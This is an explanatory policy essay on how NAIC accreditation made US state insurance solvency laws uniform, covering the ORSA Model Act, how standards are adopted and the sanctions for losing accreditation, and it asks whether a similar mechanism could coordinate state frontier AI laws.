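# NAIC accreditation as a means of making state laws uniform, and whether it could work for frontier AI laws

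## State insurance regulation, model laws and the ORSA Model Act

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is the private association of the officials who head insurance regulation in the fifty US states, the District of Columbia and the territories. It drafts model laws, which are statutes it offers to legislatures. Since 1990 it has also run an accreditation program, which certifies state insurance departments for their supervision of insurers' solvency (their ability to pay claims). A department can be accredited only if its state has enacted certain model laws or something close to them. The NAIC cannot force legislatures to do this, but all fifty states are accredited, and their solvency laws have become much alike. Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, now raise a similar problem, because separate states are writing rules for companies that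 operate in all of them.

### Why the states regulate insurance

In the United States, the states are the main regulators of insurers, while banks and securities firms answer to federal regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Insurance Regulation* (2018) traces the states' leading role back to 1868, when the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that issuing an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which left regulation to the states. But in 1944 the Court held in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* that insurance sold across state lines is interstate commerce and that federal antitrust law applies to it. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, the ruling put more than 75 years of state insurance law in doubt. It also threatened the uniform pricing that state law allowed, which many people at the time thought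 insurers needed to stay solvent.

Congress responded within a year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of March 1945. The Act opens by declaring that state regulation of insurance is in the public interest and that Congress's silence is no barrier to it (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Regulation of Insurance*, 2023). Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce even where Congress has not legislated, and the declaration largely removed that ground for challenging state insurance laws.

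The act's other main provision concerns what happens when Congress does legislate. Ordinarily, a federal statute displaces any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Under McCarran-Ferguson, however, a federal statute does not displace a state law regulating insurance "unless such Act specifically relates to the business of insurance". In its brief in *Humana v. Forsyth*, the U.S. Department of Justice described the provision as a special rule for reading statutes. Congress was worried that a court might later read federal laws it had not yet passed, or had not thought of in 1945, as displacing state insurance rules.

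The protection has limits. Federal antitrust statutes still apply to insurance to the extent that state law does not regulate it, which gave each state a reason to have a working insurance code. Agreements to boycott or coerce fall under the Sherman Act whatever the states do, and a 2021 amendment opened health insurance to antitrust law as well. Most importantly, Congress can take back insurance regulation by passing a law that mentions insurance by name. The 2016 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance Regulation* describes recurring suggestions that it do so. So far Congress has stopped well short of that. After the 2008 financial crisis it created a Federal Insurance Office inside the Treasury, but *National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, points out that the office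 can monitor the industry but cannot supervise it. The states therefore built their system under a federal statute that left insurance regulation to them, knowing that Congress could take it back.

### The home state

Every insurer has a legal base in one state, called its domicile or home state. *Do Unto Others*, an article by the law firm Kramer Levin, notes that an insurer incorporated in one state can hold licenses in as many as 49 others and must obey the laws of each. Those other states approve its policies and rates where their law requires approval, license its agents and monitor how it treats customers.

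Solvency is different because examiners have to go through a company's reserves, investments and accounts to judge whether it can pay its claims, and little is gained when dozens of departments do this separately for the same company. The states therefore share the work. Under the NAIC's Model Law on Examinations, which accredited states must enact in some form, a commissioner must examine every insurer licensed in the state at least once every five years. The commissioner may instead accept the report of the insurer's home state, provided, among other things, that the home state is accredited. NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) puts the saving from avoiding duplicate examinations at millions of dollars.

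Regulators do seem to use the shortcut. All five state departments that GAO interviewed (Illinois, Kentucky, North Dakota, Vermont and Washington) said that accreditation lets them rely on other departments' assessments of an insurer's finances. Two industry associations told GAO that insurers generally need to respond to only one regulator, when they might otherwise face one in each state. GAO does not generalize from this small sample of departments, but their account is consistent with the statutes.

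Congress has made this reliance compulsory for reinsurers, which sell insurance to other insurers. Under a 2010 provision, which Counsel Stack's *Regulation of reinsurer solvency* reproduces, a reinsurer's home state has sole responsibility for regulating its solvency if that state is accredited or has solvency requirements substantially similar to those for accreditation.

Under this arrangement, weak regulation in an insurer's home state can harm policyholders in other states. Suppose an insurer based in state A has 10,000 policyholders there, 60,000 in B and 30,000 in C. State A requires little capital and has too few examiners to notice that the company is underpricing its policies. The commissioners of B and C have good laws and competent staff, but they rely on A's reports instead of examining the insurer's books themselves. If the insurer fails after a bad year, each state's guaranty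 fund covers its residents' claims up to a limit, and policyholders bear the rest. If losses are spread evenly across policyholders, 90% of the damage falls outside A. Meanwhile, A has had the jobs and tax revenue from hosting the company. It therefore has less reason than B or C to tighten its law, and neither B nor C has a vote in its legislature.

GAO's *The NAIC Accreditation Program Can Be Improved* (2001) blamed weak solvency regulation in Tennessee, Mississippi and three other states for an eight-year, $200 million fraud that caused seven insurance companies to fail.

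There is also some evidence that states respond to the incentive in the example, though it comes from an unusual part of the industry. Tang (2023), in *Regulatory Competition in the US Life Insurance Industry*, studied captives, subsidiaries that take on liabilities from policies a life insurer has already sold. The state where the captive is located sets the capital required to back those liabilities, and it need not be the insurer's home state or the customer's. Tang describes Lincoln, a life insurer with an operating company in Indiana and a captive in Vermont. When Lincoln sells a policy in Massachusetts and moves the liability to the captive, Vermont sets the capital requirement, while the Massachusetts guaranty fund and the customer bear the cost of a default.

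By 2019, 22 states had passed laws to let insurers set up captives, and the states that bore less of the default risk were more likely to allow them and to require less capital. In Tang's model, competition between states lowers capital requirements by 19 percent. A single federal regulator setting one national requirement would cut expected default costs by $2.4 billion, but it would also raise prices, costing consumers $880 million. These dollar figures depend on many modeling choices, and Tang notes that competition can do good where regulators would otherwise be too strict. But the pattern of which states set low requirements appears in the data independently of the model, and it is what we would expect from the example of A, B and C.

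### What the NAIC can and cannot do

To protect themselves, B and C could examine the insurer on their own, which is expensive, or ask Congress to set a national standard, which would mean giving up some of their authority. They could also try to bring A's law up to theirs. State insurance officials have been trying to coordinate in this way since 1871, when, according to NAIC's *Our Story*, they founded the association.

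The NAIC is a private, tax-exempt corporation, but its members are all public officials, and the Internal Revenue Service treats it as an instrumentality wholly owned by the states. GAO calculates that about 94 percent of its 2024 revenue of some $161 million came from fees paid by insurers that file data with it and by organizations that buy its data or use its systems, so legislatures do not fund most of its work. The power to license, fine or close down an insurer belongs to the NAIC's members rather than the NAIC itself, and each member holds it within one state and under that state's law.

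The NAIC also cannot legislate. A model law becomes law in a state only when the legislature passes it and the governor signs it, and the legislature can change the wording or ignore the model. The Congressional Research Service calls this process lengthy and uncertain. One regulator told GAO that it can take years, particularly where the legislature meets infrequently or rewrites much of the draft.

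Since 2007, the NAIC has required a proposed model law to pass two tests. The subject must call for a national minimum or for uniformity, and the association must commit substantial NAIC and state regulator staff time to getting the law adopted. Drafting takes place in public meetings, with comments from industry and consumer groups. The text then needs a two-thirds vote of both the responsible committee and the full membership. Commissioners who vote for the model also commit to spending resources on getting it adopted in their own states. The NAIC's stated goal is for a majority of states to adopt the model within three years, with as few changes as possible. A subject that fails the two tests can still be covered by a guideline, which states may use as a statement of good practice.

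A commissioner's promise has some value, but commissioners do not control legislatures. GAO raised this objection in 1991, soon after accreditation began, when it told Congress that it did not believe the NAIC could build a national system of uniform regulation, because the association lacked the authority to make states adopt its standards or enforce them. GAO was right about the NAIC's legal powers, and still would be today, but its forecast has held up less well, at least for the text of the statutes. The NAIC's *Model Laws* credits the states' adoption of its models with having largely harmonized the legal framework of insurance. This is the NAIC's assessment of its own work, and it covers many models that have nothing to do with accreditation. The claim is most credible for solvency, where the NAIC attached a consequence to not enacting its models.

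### The ORSA Model Act

The ORSA Model Act, a solvency law, shows the process fairly clearly because it was new to every state at about the same time. ORSA stands for Own Risk and Solvency Assessment. NAMIC's *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, a position paper from a trade association of mutual insurers, traces the idea to a 2005 British rule that the European Union later took up. American regulators turned to it after the insurance group AIG nearly collapsed in 2008. According to NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, heavy losses at a London-based affiliate that was not an insurer had shown how little supervisors could see of a group as a whole. The full NAIC adopted the model act on September 12, 2012, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act*.

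NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012, committee text) requires an insurer to assess the material risks in its current business plan and whether it has enough capital to support them. The insurer must do this at least once a year and whenever its risks change significantly. It files a confidential summary with its home-state commissioner on request or, if it belongs to a group, with the commissioner of the group's lead state. The chief risk officer or an equivalent executive signs the summary and attests that the insurer uses the process it describes and that the board or a board committee has received a copy.

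An insurer is exempt from the act only if its own annual premiums are below $500 million and those of its group are below $1 billion, so a small insurer inside a large group still has to appear in a report. A commissioner can waive the reporting requirement in unusual circumstances, or impose it on an exempt company that looks troubled. The NAIC estimates that about 300 reports come in each year, roughly 200 from groups and 100 from single companies.

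Two features of the text matter for the comparison with AI, and the first is confidentiality. The summary is exempt from public-records requests and subpoenas, and private litigants cannot use it as evidence. The commissioner may share it with other regulators or the NAIC only if they agree in writing to keep it confidential. NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, says it pressed for the confidentiality rules and the size thresholds, and that it does not oppose the act in a state that keeps both and follows the model's wording.

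The act also refers insurers to a guidance manual, which the NAIC writes and can revise. A revision takes effect on January 1 of the year after the NAIC adopts it, without a further vote in any legislature. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, but once a state has enacted this one in its model form, the NAIC can change some of what insurers in that state have to do.

### The question for AI law

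California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it handles the risks of its models, so it is roughly similar to an ORSA, although these laws tend to favor publication while the ORSA act tends to favor confidentiality. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) observed in September that Congress has not enacted a comprehensive framework of its own. Congress has also not passed an equivalent of the McCarran-Ferguson Act for AI, so the state laws lack the protection that insurance law has had since 1945.

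No body coordinates these statutes, and their similarities come from copying. Illinois modeled its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, on the earlier two. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported the signing as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. Copying may be enough for three willing legislatures, but it doesn't keep their laws aligned when one of them amends its own, and it gives a reluctant fourth no reason to join. In insurance, even reluctant legislatures enacted nearly identical solvency laws without a federal statute dictating the text. How much of that was due to accreditation, and could anything like it work for frontier AI?

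## How accreditation works and how a model law becomes a standard

The NAIC adopted its first accreditation standards in June 1989 and began certifying departments against them a year later, after several large insurers had failed and Congress had opened an inquiry. By August 2001, GAO counted 47 accredited states and the District of Columbia. The NAIC's pamphlet on the program lists 53 accredited jurisdictions as of January 2026: the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

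### The four parts of the standards

Part A of the standards concerns laws and regulations. It has 22 standards for ordinary life, health, property and casualty insurers, covering matters such as the power to examine an insurer's books, minimum capital, accounting, reserves, investments and the handling of insolvent companies. The ORSA Model Act is standard 20.

Part B concerns how a department uses its powers. The department needs enough qualified analysts and examiners, who should look first at the companies most likely to be in trouble. Supervisors should check their work, and serious findings should go promptly to the commissioner. For example, Part A requires the statute under which insurers file their ORSA summaries, but without Part B a state could pass that statute and never read them. Guidelines that the NAIC introduced under Part B in 2020 set deadlines for reviewing the summaries.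 When a group has insurers based in several states, the lead state should review the group's summary and share the review within 120 days. For other summaries, the limit is 180 days.

Part C covers staff: their training, their minimum qualifications, the department's ability to keep them, and the rules for outside contractors. The review team does not count Part C when recommending whether a department should be accredited. Since 2021, departments have had to report when their salaries for certain solvency jobs fall below a set range, but low pay alone does not put a department's accreditation at risk.

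Part D covers how a department licenses new insurers and how it handles an insurer's move to a new home state or a change in who controls it. In 2001, GAO recommended that the program cover licensing and changes of ownership, because the man accused of the fraud in Tennessee, Mississippi and other states had gained control of insurers by buying them. Part D results could not affect a department's accredited status until January 2022.

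Nearly all of this applies only to multi-state insurers. An insurer counts as one if it is licensed or does business in at least one state besides its home state, if it reinsures risks in two or more states, or if it meets any of a few other tests. As far as accreditation is concerned, a state can regulate a purely local insurer however it likes, which makes sense if the point is to protect policyholders in other states. Companies applying for their first license under Part D are an exception, because a new company has not yet done business anywhere.

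The parts also cover different kinds of company. Part A leaves out title insurers and most captives, and it applies only its capital standard to health maintenance organizations and similar bodies. Part B covers nearly every kind of multi-state insurer. This coverage may change. In fall 2024 the NAIC set up a working group to check whether the program's scope still fits the industry, and NAIC (2026) describes surveys the group has conducted on the kinds of insurer in each state.

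### How a review works

Each department goes through a full review every five years. About a year beforehand, a shorter pre-accreditation review checks its financial analysis and examinations for weaknesses. The department then completes a self-evaluation guide, citing the laws and regulations it believes satisfy Part A and describing its procedures and staff.

The NAIC's lawyers check the legal part. They review the department's answers and, where necessary, the statutes themselves, and write a report on whether the state complies. If they find problems, the report lists them and recommends changes to the law, and the department has to respond formally. The lawyers usually finish this report before anyone visits the state, so they review its laws mostly on paper.

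A review team then visits for three to five days. The team generally has three to eight members, depending on how many multi-state insurers are based in the state, and should include at least one former senior regulator with no stake in the outcome. The NAIC pays the members by the hour, and the department may object to any of them. They interview staff, meet the commissioner, and read the examination reports, working papers and licensing files for selected companies. An NAIC employee observes each visit to help keep reviews consistent across states. At the end, the members agree on a recommendation in private and go over their findings with the department.

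The Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Committee, known as the F Committee, makes the decision. Its members are insurance commissioners from around the country. It normally considers the reports at one of the NAIC's three national meetings each year, in a session open only to regulators because the discussion can involve confidential information about departments and insurers. The department's representatives attend to answer questions and then leave. The committee can reject the team's recommendation, but it must give reasons based on facts relevant to the standards.

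According to the minutes in NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee* (2026), the committee voted in closed session on March 22, 2026, to continue the accreditation of New Jersey and Tennessee. The chair announced the result at the public meeting the next day. The minutes in NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation (F) Committee* (2023) show that the committee did the same three years earlier for Nebraska, Virginia and West Virginia. The commissioners of Nebraska and Virginia were committee members at the time. This is fairly literal peer review, because every committee member runs a department that will come before the committee within five years.

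The committee can let an accredited department keep its status, put it on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation. A state cannot appeal probation, which comes with a letter setting out conditions. A department that keeps its accreditation while on probation gets the same public acknowledgment as other accredited departments. A state can appeal a suspension or revocation to a hearing panel, and it keeps its full status during the appeal. The NAIC announces the loss of status only after the chance to appeal has lapsed or the panel has upheld the decision.

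Different rules apply to a department seeking accreditation. If it receives an unfavorable decision, it has 15 days to withdraw its request, appeal, or ask the committee to hold the decision while the legislature or the department fixes the problem. Because every state is now accredited, these rules matter mainly to the remaining territories and to any state that loses its accreditation.

The NAIC suspended Tennessee's accreditation in March 2000, after the fraud had come to light, and reinstated it that September following another site visit. A suspension doesn't change a department's legal powers, but NAIC (2018), a brief for legislators, warns that insurers might leave the state and that the department's reputation might suffer.

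Between full reviews, the department updates its self-evaluation on each anniversary of its accreditation. NAIC staff summarize the update for the committee, which can impose the same sanctions as after a full review. The committee can also order a special review if it learns that a state may no longer meet the standards. These checks matter especially for statutes, because without them a legislature could pass a model law to satisfy one review, then amend or repeal it without scrutiny for years.

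### How closely state law must follow a model

Under standard 20, state law should contain the ORSA Model Act "or a substantially similar law". Standard 17 is looser. It requires a state to show that it has a "regulatory framework" for managing general agents, such as the one in the NAIC's model act or similar provisions. These agents are firms that run parts of an insurer's business, such as deciding which risks to accept. A legislature could therefore organize its rules for them in its own way, but for ORSA it has to adopt the NAIC's text or something close to it. A state that has no managing general agents, or does not allow them, is also exempt from standard 17, while standard 20 has no such exemption.

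Some standards do not cite a model law. Under standard 7, for example, the amount of any single risk that a property and liability insurer keeps may not exceed 10% of its capital and surplus. Each state can write that limit into law in its own words.

To apply the "substantially similar" test, the NAIC lists a model's "significant elements", the provisions that a state's version needs to have. It writes each list as a set of questions. A recent list covers the 2020 amendments to the NAIC's models on insurance holding companies, which introduced a group capital calculation and a liquidity stress test. The calculation measures the capital of a whole insurance group, including its non-insurance companies, and the stress test estimates how much in assets large life insurers would have to sell in a crisis. The questions include whether the group's ultimate owner must file the calculation every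 year, whether the lead state can demand it from an exempt group that gets into trouble, and whether the law stops insurers from publicizing the results. A state can use its own wording as long as its law includes the substance of each element.

The list also shows where state laws may differ. It includes a question about whether a group must file the calculation at least once before the commissioner can exempt it, but accreditation does not require this. States can therefore require or waive the first filing without affecting their accreditation.

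GAO complained in 1993 that reviewers interpreted the standards permissively and had no criteria for deciding what was "substantially similar". Lists of this kind address the lack of criteria, at least on paper. The F Committee also gives advisory opinions on whether a state's law is similar enough, so a department can find out before its next review.

The test can also be too weak for some purposes. In 2019 the NAIC amended its reinsurance models to carry out an agreement between the United States and the European Union. States could meet the accreditation standard with substantially similar text, but to avoid federal preemption their rules had to be "consistent" with the agreement. The NAIC warned that this might be a stricter test and encouraged states to adopt the amendments in almost identical form.

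The NAIC classes some amendments to model laws as "acceptable, but not required", so states can adopt or ignore them without endangering their accreditation. According to NAIC's *New or Revised Financial Solvency Regulation-Related Model Laws and Regulations* (2024), the committee put the 2021 amendments on insurers in receivership in this class, even though they changed the same holding company models as the mandatory 2020 amendments. Two accredited states can therefore have different versions of the same model law.

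A state doesn't always need a statute to meet a standard. The introduction to Part A allows it to comply through a law, a regulation, an administrative practice based on the commissioner's general authority, or a combination of these. For the 2020 holding company amendments, the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation planned to combine a 2025 statute, SB 831, with its own rules. The options also depend on the wording of each standard. Standard 15, on filing financial statements with the NAIC, accepts "statute, regulation or practice", while standard 20 refers to state law.

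### How a model law becomes a standard

Accredited states do not have to act on a model law just because the NAIC has adopted it. To make the model an accreditation standard, its proposers must submit a separate proposal to the F Committee with five statements. They must explain how the standard relates directly to supervising solvency and why it may be desirable for every jurisdiction to adopt it. They must report how many jurisdictions already have something similar and how it has worked there. They must say whether states need substantially similar text or only a regulatory framework and, if similar text is needed, recommend the significant elements. They must also estimate the cost to insurers and insurance departments, if it is "reasonably quantifiable".

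The proposals for the 2020 holding company amendments, which NAIC reproduces in the committee's 2023 papers, show how demanding this is. The working group behind the capital calculation made a reasonable case on solvency, writing that regulators could already obtain information about the capital of an insurer's affiliates but had no consistent way to analyze it. The task force behind the stress test explained that even states with no large life insurance group should pass the law, because insurers often move between groups and any state might become the lead state for a large one.

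The other answers were less substantial. Neither body knew of any state that had adopted the amendments, though both had heard that many had begun the process, so they had no experience to report. The NAIC had done no cost-benefit analysis, and both bodies thought the costs could not reasonably be quantified. These gaps did not stop the proposals, so although the statements oblige proposers to give reasons, a weak answer does not seem to be enough to block a proposal.

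Opponents can argue that a model law is not related closely enough to solvency to become a standard. In 2007 the committee considered requiring states to adopt a model act on the receivership of failed insurers. NOLHGA, the national organization of life and health guaranty associations, argued in *NAIC To Hold June Hearing on Proposed Changes to Financial Accreditation Standards* (2007) that laws about what happens after an insurer fails do not directly relate to monitoring its solvency. The committee still put the proposal out for a year of comment, along with one on audits, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Accreditation Process Under Debate* (2007). Both models appear in the current standards.

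The process follows a fixed calendar and involves the F Committee, the NAIC's Executive Committee and its Plenary (the meeting of the full membership). The table shows the general timetable alongside the dates for the holding company amendments.

| When | Step | Holding company amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, year 1 | The F Committee discusses the proposal | March 2021 |
| Summer, year 1 | The committee hears public testimony and decides whether to put the proposal out for comment | August 2021 |
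| Fall, year 1 | The Executive Committee and Plenary vote on putting it out for comment | Fall 2021 |
| January 1 to December 31, year 2 | One-year comment period, called exposure | 2022 |
| Spring, year 3 | The F Committee reviews the proposal again | March 2023 |
| Summer, year 3 | The F Committee holds a public hearing and votes; 60% must approve | August 2023 |
| Fall, year 3 | The Executive Committee and Plenary vote; 60% must approve | Fall 2023 |
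| January 1, year 6 | The standard takes effect | January 1, 2026 |

The last step takes so long because a standard becomes effective two years after the January 1 that follows the final vote. The law firm Mitchell Williams (2023) reported that the Executive Committee approved the holding company standard at the fall 2023 meeting, which makes its effective date January 1, 2026. The two years give every legislature at least one regular session to act in, including the few that meet only every other year. Counting from the start of the comment period, states and insurers get four full years' notice.

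The comment period can draw few comments. For the holding company amendments, it drew two letters, both about risk retention groups, which are insurers owned by the businesses they cover. The committee had made the more important change before the comment period began, when it dropped the original proposal's requirement that every insurance group file the capital calculation at least once.

If all fifteen members of the F Committee vote, nine are enough to approve a standard. This 60% threshold is a little lower than the two-thirds the NAIC needs to adopt a model law. A commissioner who votes against a standard still has to get it into state law or risk losing the department's accreditation. Legislators have no vote at any stage. The NAIC notifies their national associations, the governors' association, and industry and consumer groups of proposed standards, and these groups can comment like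 anyone else.

When the normal calendar is too slow, the committee can waive it by a three-quarters vote (twelve of fifteen members). It must then explain why the matter is urgent and summarize the positions of those affected. The Executive Committee and Plenary must also approve by a 60% vote.

The sponsors of the holding company amendments asked for a waiver because, under the agreement with the European Union, the states needed a group capital calculation in place by November 7, 2022. Otherwise, European regulators might apply their own capital rules to American groups operating there. The committee had expedited the 2019 reinsurance amendments, which arose from the same agreement. This time it kept the 2026 date for all states, which gave legislatures the normal amount of time, and only "strongly encouraged" states with affected groups to act by the November deadline.

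### Changes that need no new legislation

Much of the detail in solvency regulation is in NAIC manuals rather than model laws, and changes to the manuals become part of the standards far more quickly. Standard 3, for example, requires insurers to follow the 2001 version of the NAIC's accounting manual and every later revision that the F Committee has adopted. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and it means the requirement changes when the document does. The accreditation standards incorporate six publications this way, covering accounting, financial statements, capital formulas, examinations, the valuation of investments and the calculation of life insurance reserves.

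Each spring the committee reviews the previous year's revisions. The group that wrote them sends a memo saying whether it considers them "significant" for accreditation. If it doesn't, the committee can adopt them immediately. The committee did this unanimously for all six publications in March 2023 and again in March 2026.

A change that is insignificant in this sense can still matter a good deal to insurers. NAIC's list of 2025 revisions to the accounting manual includes a new guideline for life insurers that pass business to reinsurers. It requires them to test whether their reserves are adequate by projecting their cash flows, taking the reinsurance into account. No legislature had to vote on it as a new accreditation requirement.

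For a revision to bind insurers, state law must also refer to the manuals. Indiana's insurance code does, and a memo from the Indiana Department of Insurance (2025) lists recent amendments to the NAIC's accounting, examination, analysis and capital manuals, among others. The ORSA guidance manual works similarly.

Sometimes a manual replaces a model. In March 2023 the committee stopped requiring states to adopt a model regulation on actuaries' opinions about life insurers' reserves, because the NAIC's valuation manual now covered the same subject. States could keep their versions of the regulation, but they now had to adopt the manual to be accredited. Later revisions to the manual can go through the annual spring vote.

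The standards on practices, staff and licensing in Parts B, C and D can also change without the year of comment or the two-year wait. In 2025 the committee proposed that departments give more information in the self-evaluation guide about their multi-state insurers and staffing changes. It allowed 30 days for comments, received no letters (NAIC, 2025), and adopted the changes unanimously at its fall meeting. At the same meeting it adopted new wording for the standard on contractors. Under this wording, set out in NAIC's *Review Team Guidelines* (2025), contractors who help supervise insurers should disclose conflicts of interest and agree to keep insurers' information confidential.

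## What a state stands to lose without accreditation

Losing accreditation matters mainly because other states' laws make it hard to ignore, since the NAIC itself cannot fine a state or close its insurance department. Every accredited state has some version of the same examination law, which limits when its commissioner can rely on another department's work.

### The rule on examination reports

Under the 1991 Model Law on Examinations, reproduced in *Insurance Regulation in the United States* (Randall 1999), other states can normally accept a home state's report only if that state's department was accredited at the time of the examination. If it was not, they can accept the report only if an accredited department supervised the work, or if an examiner from an accredited department took part, reviewed the working papers and swore that the examination met that department's standards. Otherwise,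 a commissioner in another state has to send examiners to meet the law's five-year deadline.

The rule also constrains states that would rather overlook another state's lapse. Randall reasons that an accredited state could lose its own status by accepting a report that doesn't qualify. Commissioners therefore don't need to agree to punish anyone, which would be awkward because they are colleagues and meet three times a year.

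The cost of losing accreditation falls on insurers. GAO pointed out in 1993 that the rule does not penalize the unaccredited state directly, and that the NAIC expected insurers to lobby their home states to avoid paying for several examinations. The loss affects every multi-state insurer based in the state, whichever standard the state failed to meet. Jon Harkavy, a lawyer at Risk Services and a critic of the program, gives an example in ThinkAdvisor's *Do NAIC Accreditation Standards Violate Anti Trust Law* (2012). If a state lost accreditation over its treatment of risk retention groups, other states would also have to refuse its examinations of ordinary insurers. Harkavy considers this unfair, and perhaps it is, but it gives a life insurer a reason to support a bill unrelated to life insurance.

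An insurer that cannot persuade its legislature to pass the laws required for accreditation can move its legal home to an accredited state. Randall expected legislators to worry about this because the state would lose tax revenue and jobs. The loss of jobs is less certain than the loss of tax revenue, since a company can change its legal home without moving its offices. Even if the offices stayed, the state's insurance commissioner would no longer be the company's lead supervisor, so the commissioner also has a reason to press the legislature.

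If a state loses accreditation, reinsurers based there may also lose the benefit of a 2010 federal rule that makes their home state their sole solvency regulator.

### An insurer licensed in 30 states

Suppose an insurer is based in state A and licensed in 29 other states, all accredited. Assume that a full examination costs the company $300,000 in fees and staff time, and that bringing in an examiner from an accredited state adds $50,000 (both figures are invented). The table shows the cost over one five-year cycle, depending on whether A is accredited and, if it is not, how the other states respond.

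| Situation | Examinations | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| A is accredited and the others accept its report | 1 | $300,000 |
| A is not accredited and each of the others examines the insurer | 30 | $9 million |
| A is not accredited and the others join in four regional examinations | 5 | $1.5 million |
| A is not accredited, but an examiner from an accredited state takes part in its examination | 1 | $350,000 |

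If moving the legal base costs $2 million (also an assumption), a company recovers that cost in about 14 months when all 29 states send their own examiners. With four regional examinations, it takes more than eight years. With a borrowed examiner, it takes 200 years, so moving would make no financial sense.

The threat is therefore serious only if states cannot easily use the exceptions, and critics at the time thought they could. Regulators already examined large insurers jointly with neighboring states, and the team was likely to include an examiner from an accredited department. According to Randall, an executive of an insurers' trade association called borrowed examiners a "loophole", and a former Vermont commissioner dismissed the sanction as "window-dressing".

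Timing weakens the threat further, because only the department's status at the time of the examination matters. Some unaccredited states scheduled examinations for just before the rule took effect on January 1, 1994. For the same reason, a short suspension does fairly little harm. If examinations are spread evenly over five years, a six-month suspension affects about 10% of a state's multi-state insurers, and a two-year suspension about 40%.

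### From insolvencies to a sanction

The program began without this rule, as a response to a run of insurer failures in the 1980s. McCray (1992) described these failures for a federal advisory commission in *State Solvency Regulation of Property-Casualty and Life Insurance Companies*. Four property and casualty insurers failed in 1980 and 25 in 1985. Over the same period, the charges that guaranty funds impose on surviving insurers to raise money rose from $19 million to $292 million. GAO's *Property and Casualty Insurance* examined two failed companies that each left claims in more than 30 states. By the end of 1987, guaranty funds had charged other insurers more than $233 million for one and $221 million for the other.

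Congress opened an inquiry in May 1988. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Insurance company failures* (1989) records two days of subcommittee hearings that September on the failures of the Mission and Integrity insurance companies. The NAIC began designing its accreditation program in the same month as the hearings and had its first standards ready by June 1989.

The subcommittee set out its conclusions in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Failed promises* (1990). As Randall recounts, the investigators found that the failed companies had grown too fast, charged too little and relied too heavily on managing general agents. They also found fraud, and they blamed state regulators for not stepping in before the problems got out of control. Capital requirements were very low and did not depend on the risks an insurer took on. Many states barely checked license applicants, and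 some did not check them at all.

At first, a state without accreditation lost only some prestige, and as late as June 1993 GAO told Congress that peer pressure was the only penalty. The NAIC had made the model examination law a standard in 1991, but states with the law were not due to start refusing unaccredited states' examination reports until 1994. In May 1993, 26 of 51 jurisdictions had the model law or something similar, and the other 25 had only related legislation.

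The pace of accreditation roughly indicates how much the deadline mattered. The NAIC accredited two states in 1990, seven in 1991 and ten in 1992, and it suspended one of the first two, New York, in March 1993. Randall cites a June 1994 article in the trade magazine *Best's Review* called "The Sanctioned 16". If the title counts the states still unaccredited, the number of accredited states had nearly doubled in about a year. Insurers and legislatures may have been reacting to the deadline, but the NAIC had already planned 20 reviews for 1993 and Congress was considering a federal takeover, so the timing alone cannot show which of these mattered most.

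### The threat from Congress

States stood to lose much more under the federal bills than from repeat examinations. McCray describes a 1991 bill, introduced by Senator Howard Metzenbaum, under which a federal commission would have certified state insurance departments against minimum federal standards. A state without a certificate could not have licensed any insurer doing interstate business. This was accreditation run by the federal government, with a far harsher penalty. McCray thought it would have turned state regulators into administrators of a federal program.

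In 1992, Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House inquiry, instead proposed a bill that would have let insurers choose a federal license and given a new agency broad power to override state law. A second version in 1993 would have replaced state solvency standards with national ones but left states in control of matters such as rates and policy wording.

Regulators were open about the connection. Randall quotes Ohio's commissioner, Harold Duryee, telling colleagues in December 1991 that "strong insurance departments" were the only way of "staving off the federal regulation". Opponents of the bills could also cite the program. McCray called federal regulation premature given what the states were already doing, and recommended that states seek accreditation. The commission that published this advice included governors and state legislators, who had an obvious interest in the conclusion,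 but the NAIC needed someone to make this argument in Washington.

If Congress took over insurance regulation, every state would lose authority, including those that had done all the NAIC asked. One state's decision to pass a model law would barely change the odds of a takeover, so each legislature had some reason to leave the effort to the others. The threat of repeat examinations helps with that problem because their cost falls on the insurers of the state that doesn't comply. The federal threat may have done more to persuade commissioners to create the program than to persuade any one legislature to comply with it.

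The elections of November 1994 offer a partial test, because the prospect of federal regulation faded after them. Republicans won Congress, Dingell lost the committee chair, and Metzenbaum had not run again. According to Randall, the NAIC by then was mostly delaying and weakening its standards. In 1995 it extended the deadline for eight of them and began requiring sponsors of new ones to justify them in writing. In 1996 a subcommittee voted to drop six model laws, but the Executive Committee restored four. The NAIC also agreed that states could meet a standard through an established practice instead of a statute, which Part A still allows. Several previously unaccredited departments then qualified.

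This fits Randall's view that states reclaim their authority when Congress loses interest. But insurers and state legislators were attacking the program in the same years, and some large insurers were withholding fees from the NAIC, so the retreat had more than one cause. Accreditation kept spreading after the federal threat receded, reaching 47 states by 2001. The looser standards made that easier, but most states evidently still thought accreditation was worth having.

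### States that lost accreditation or could not get it

New York is the best test of the penalty because it went without accreditation for so long. The NAIC suspended its accreditation on March 6, 1993, because the state had not enacted model laws on managing general agents and on reinsurance intermediaries, the brokers and managers who arrange reinsurance. Guy Velella, who chaired the state senate's insurance committee, had blocked both bills, arguing that a private association was dictating to an elected legislature. *Failed promises* had named overreliance on managing general agents as a common feature of the insolvencies, so the NAIC could hardly treat the law on those agents as minor.

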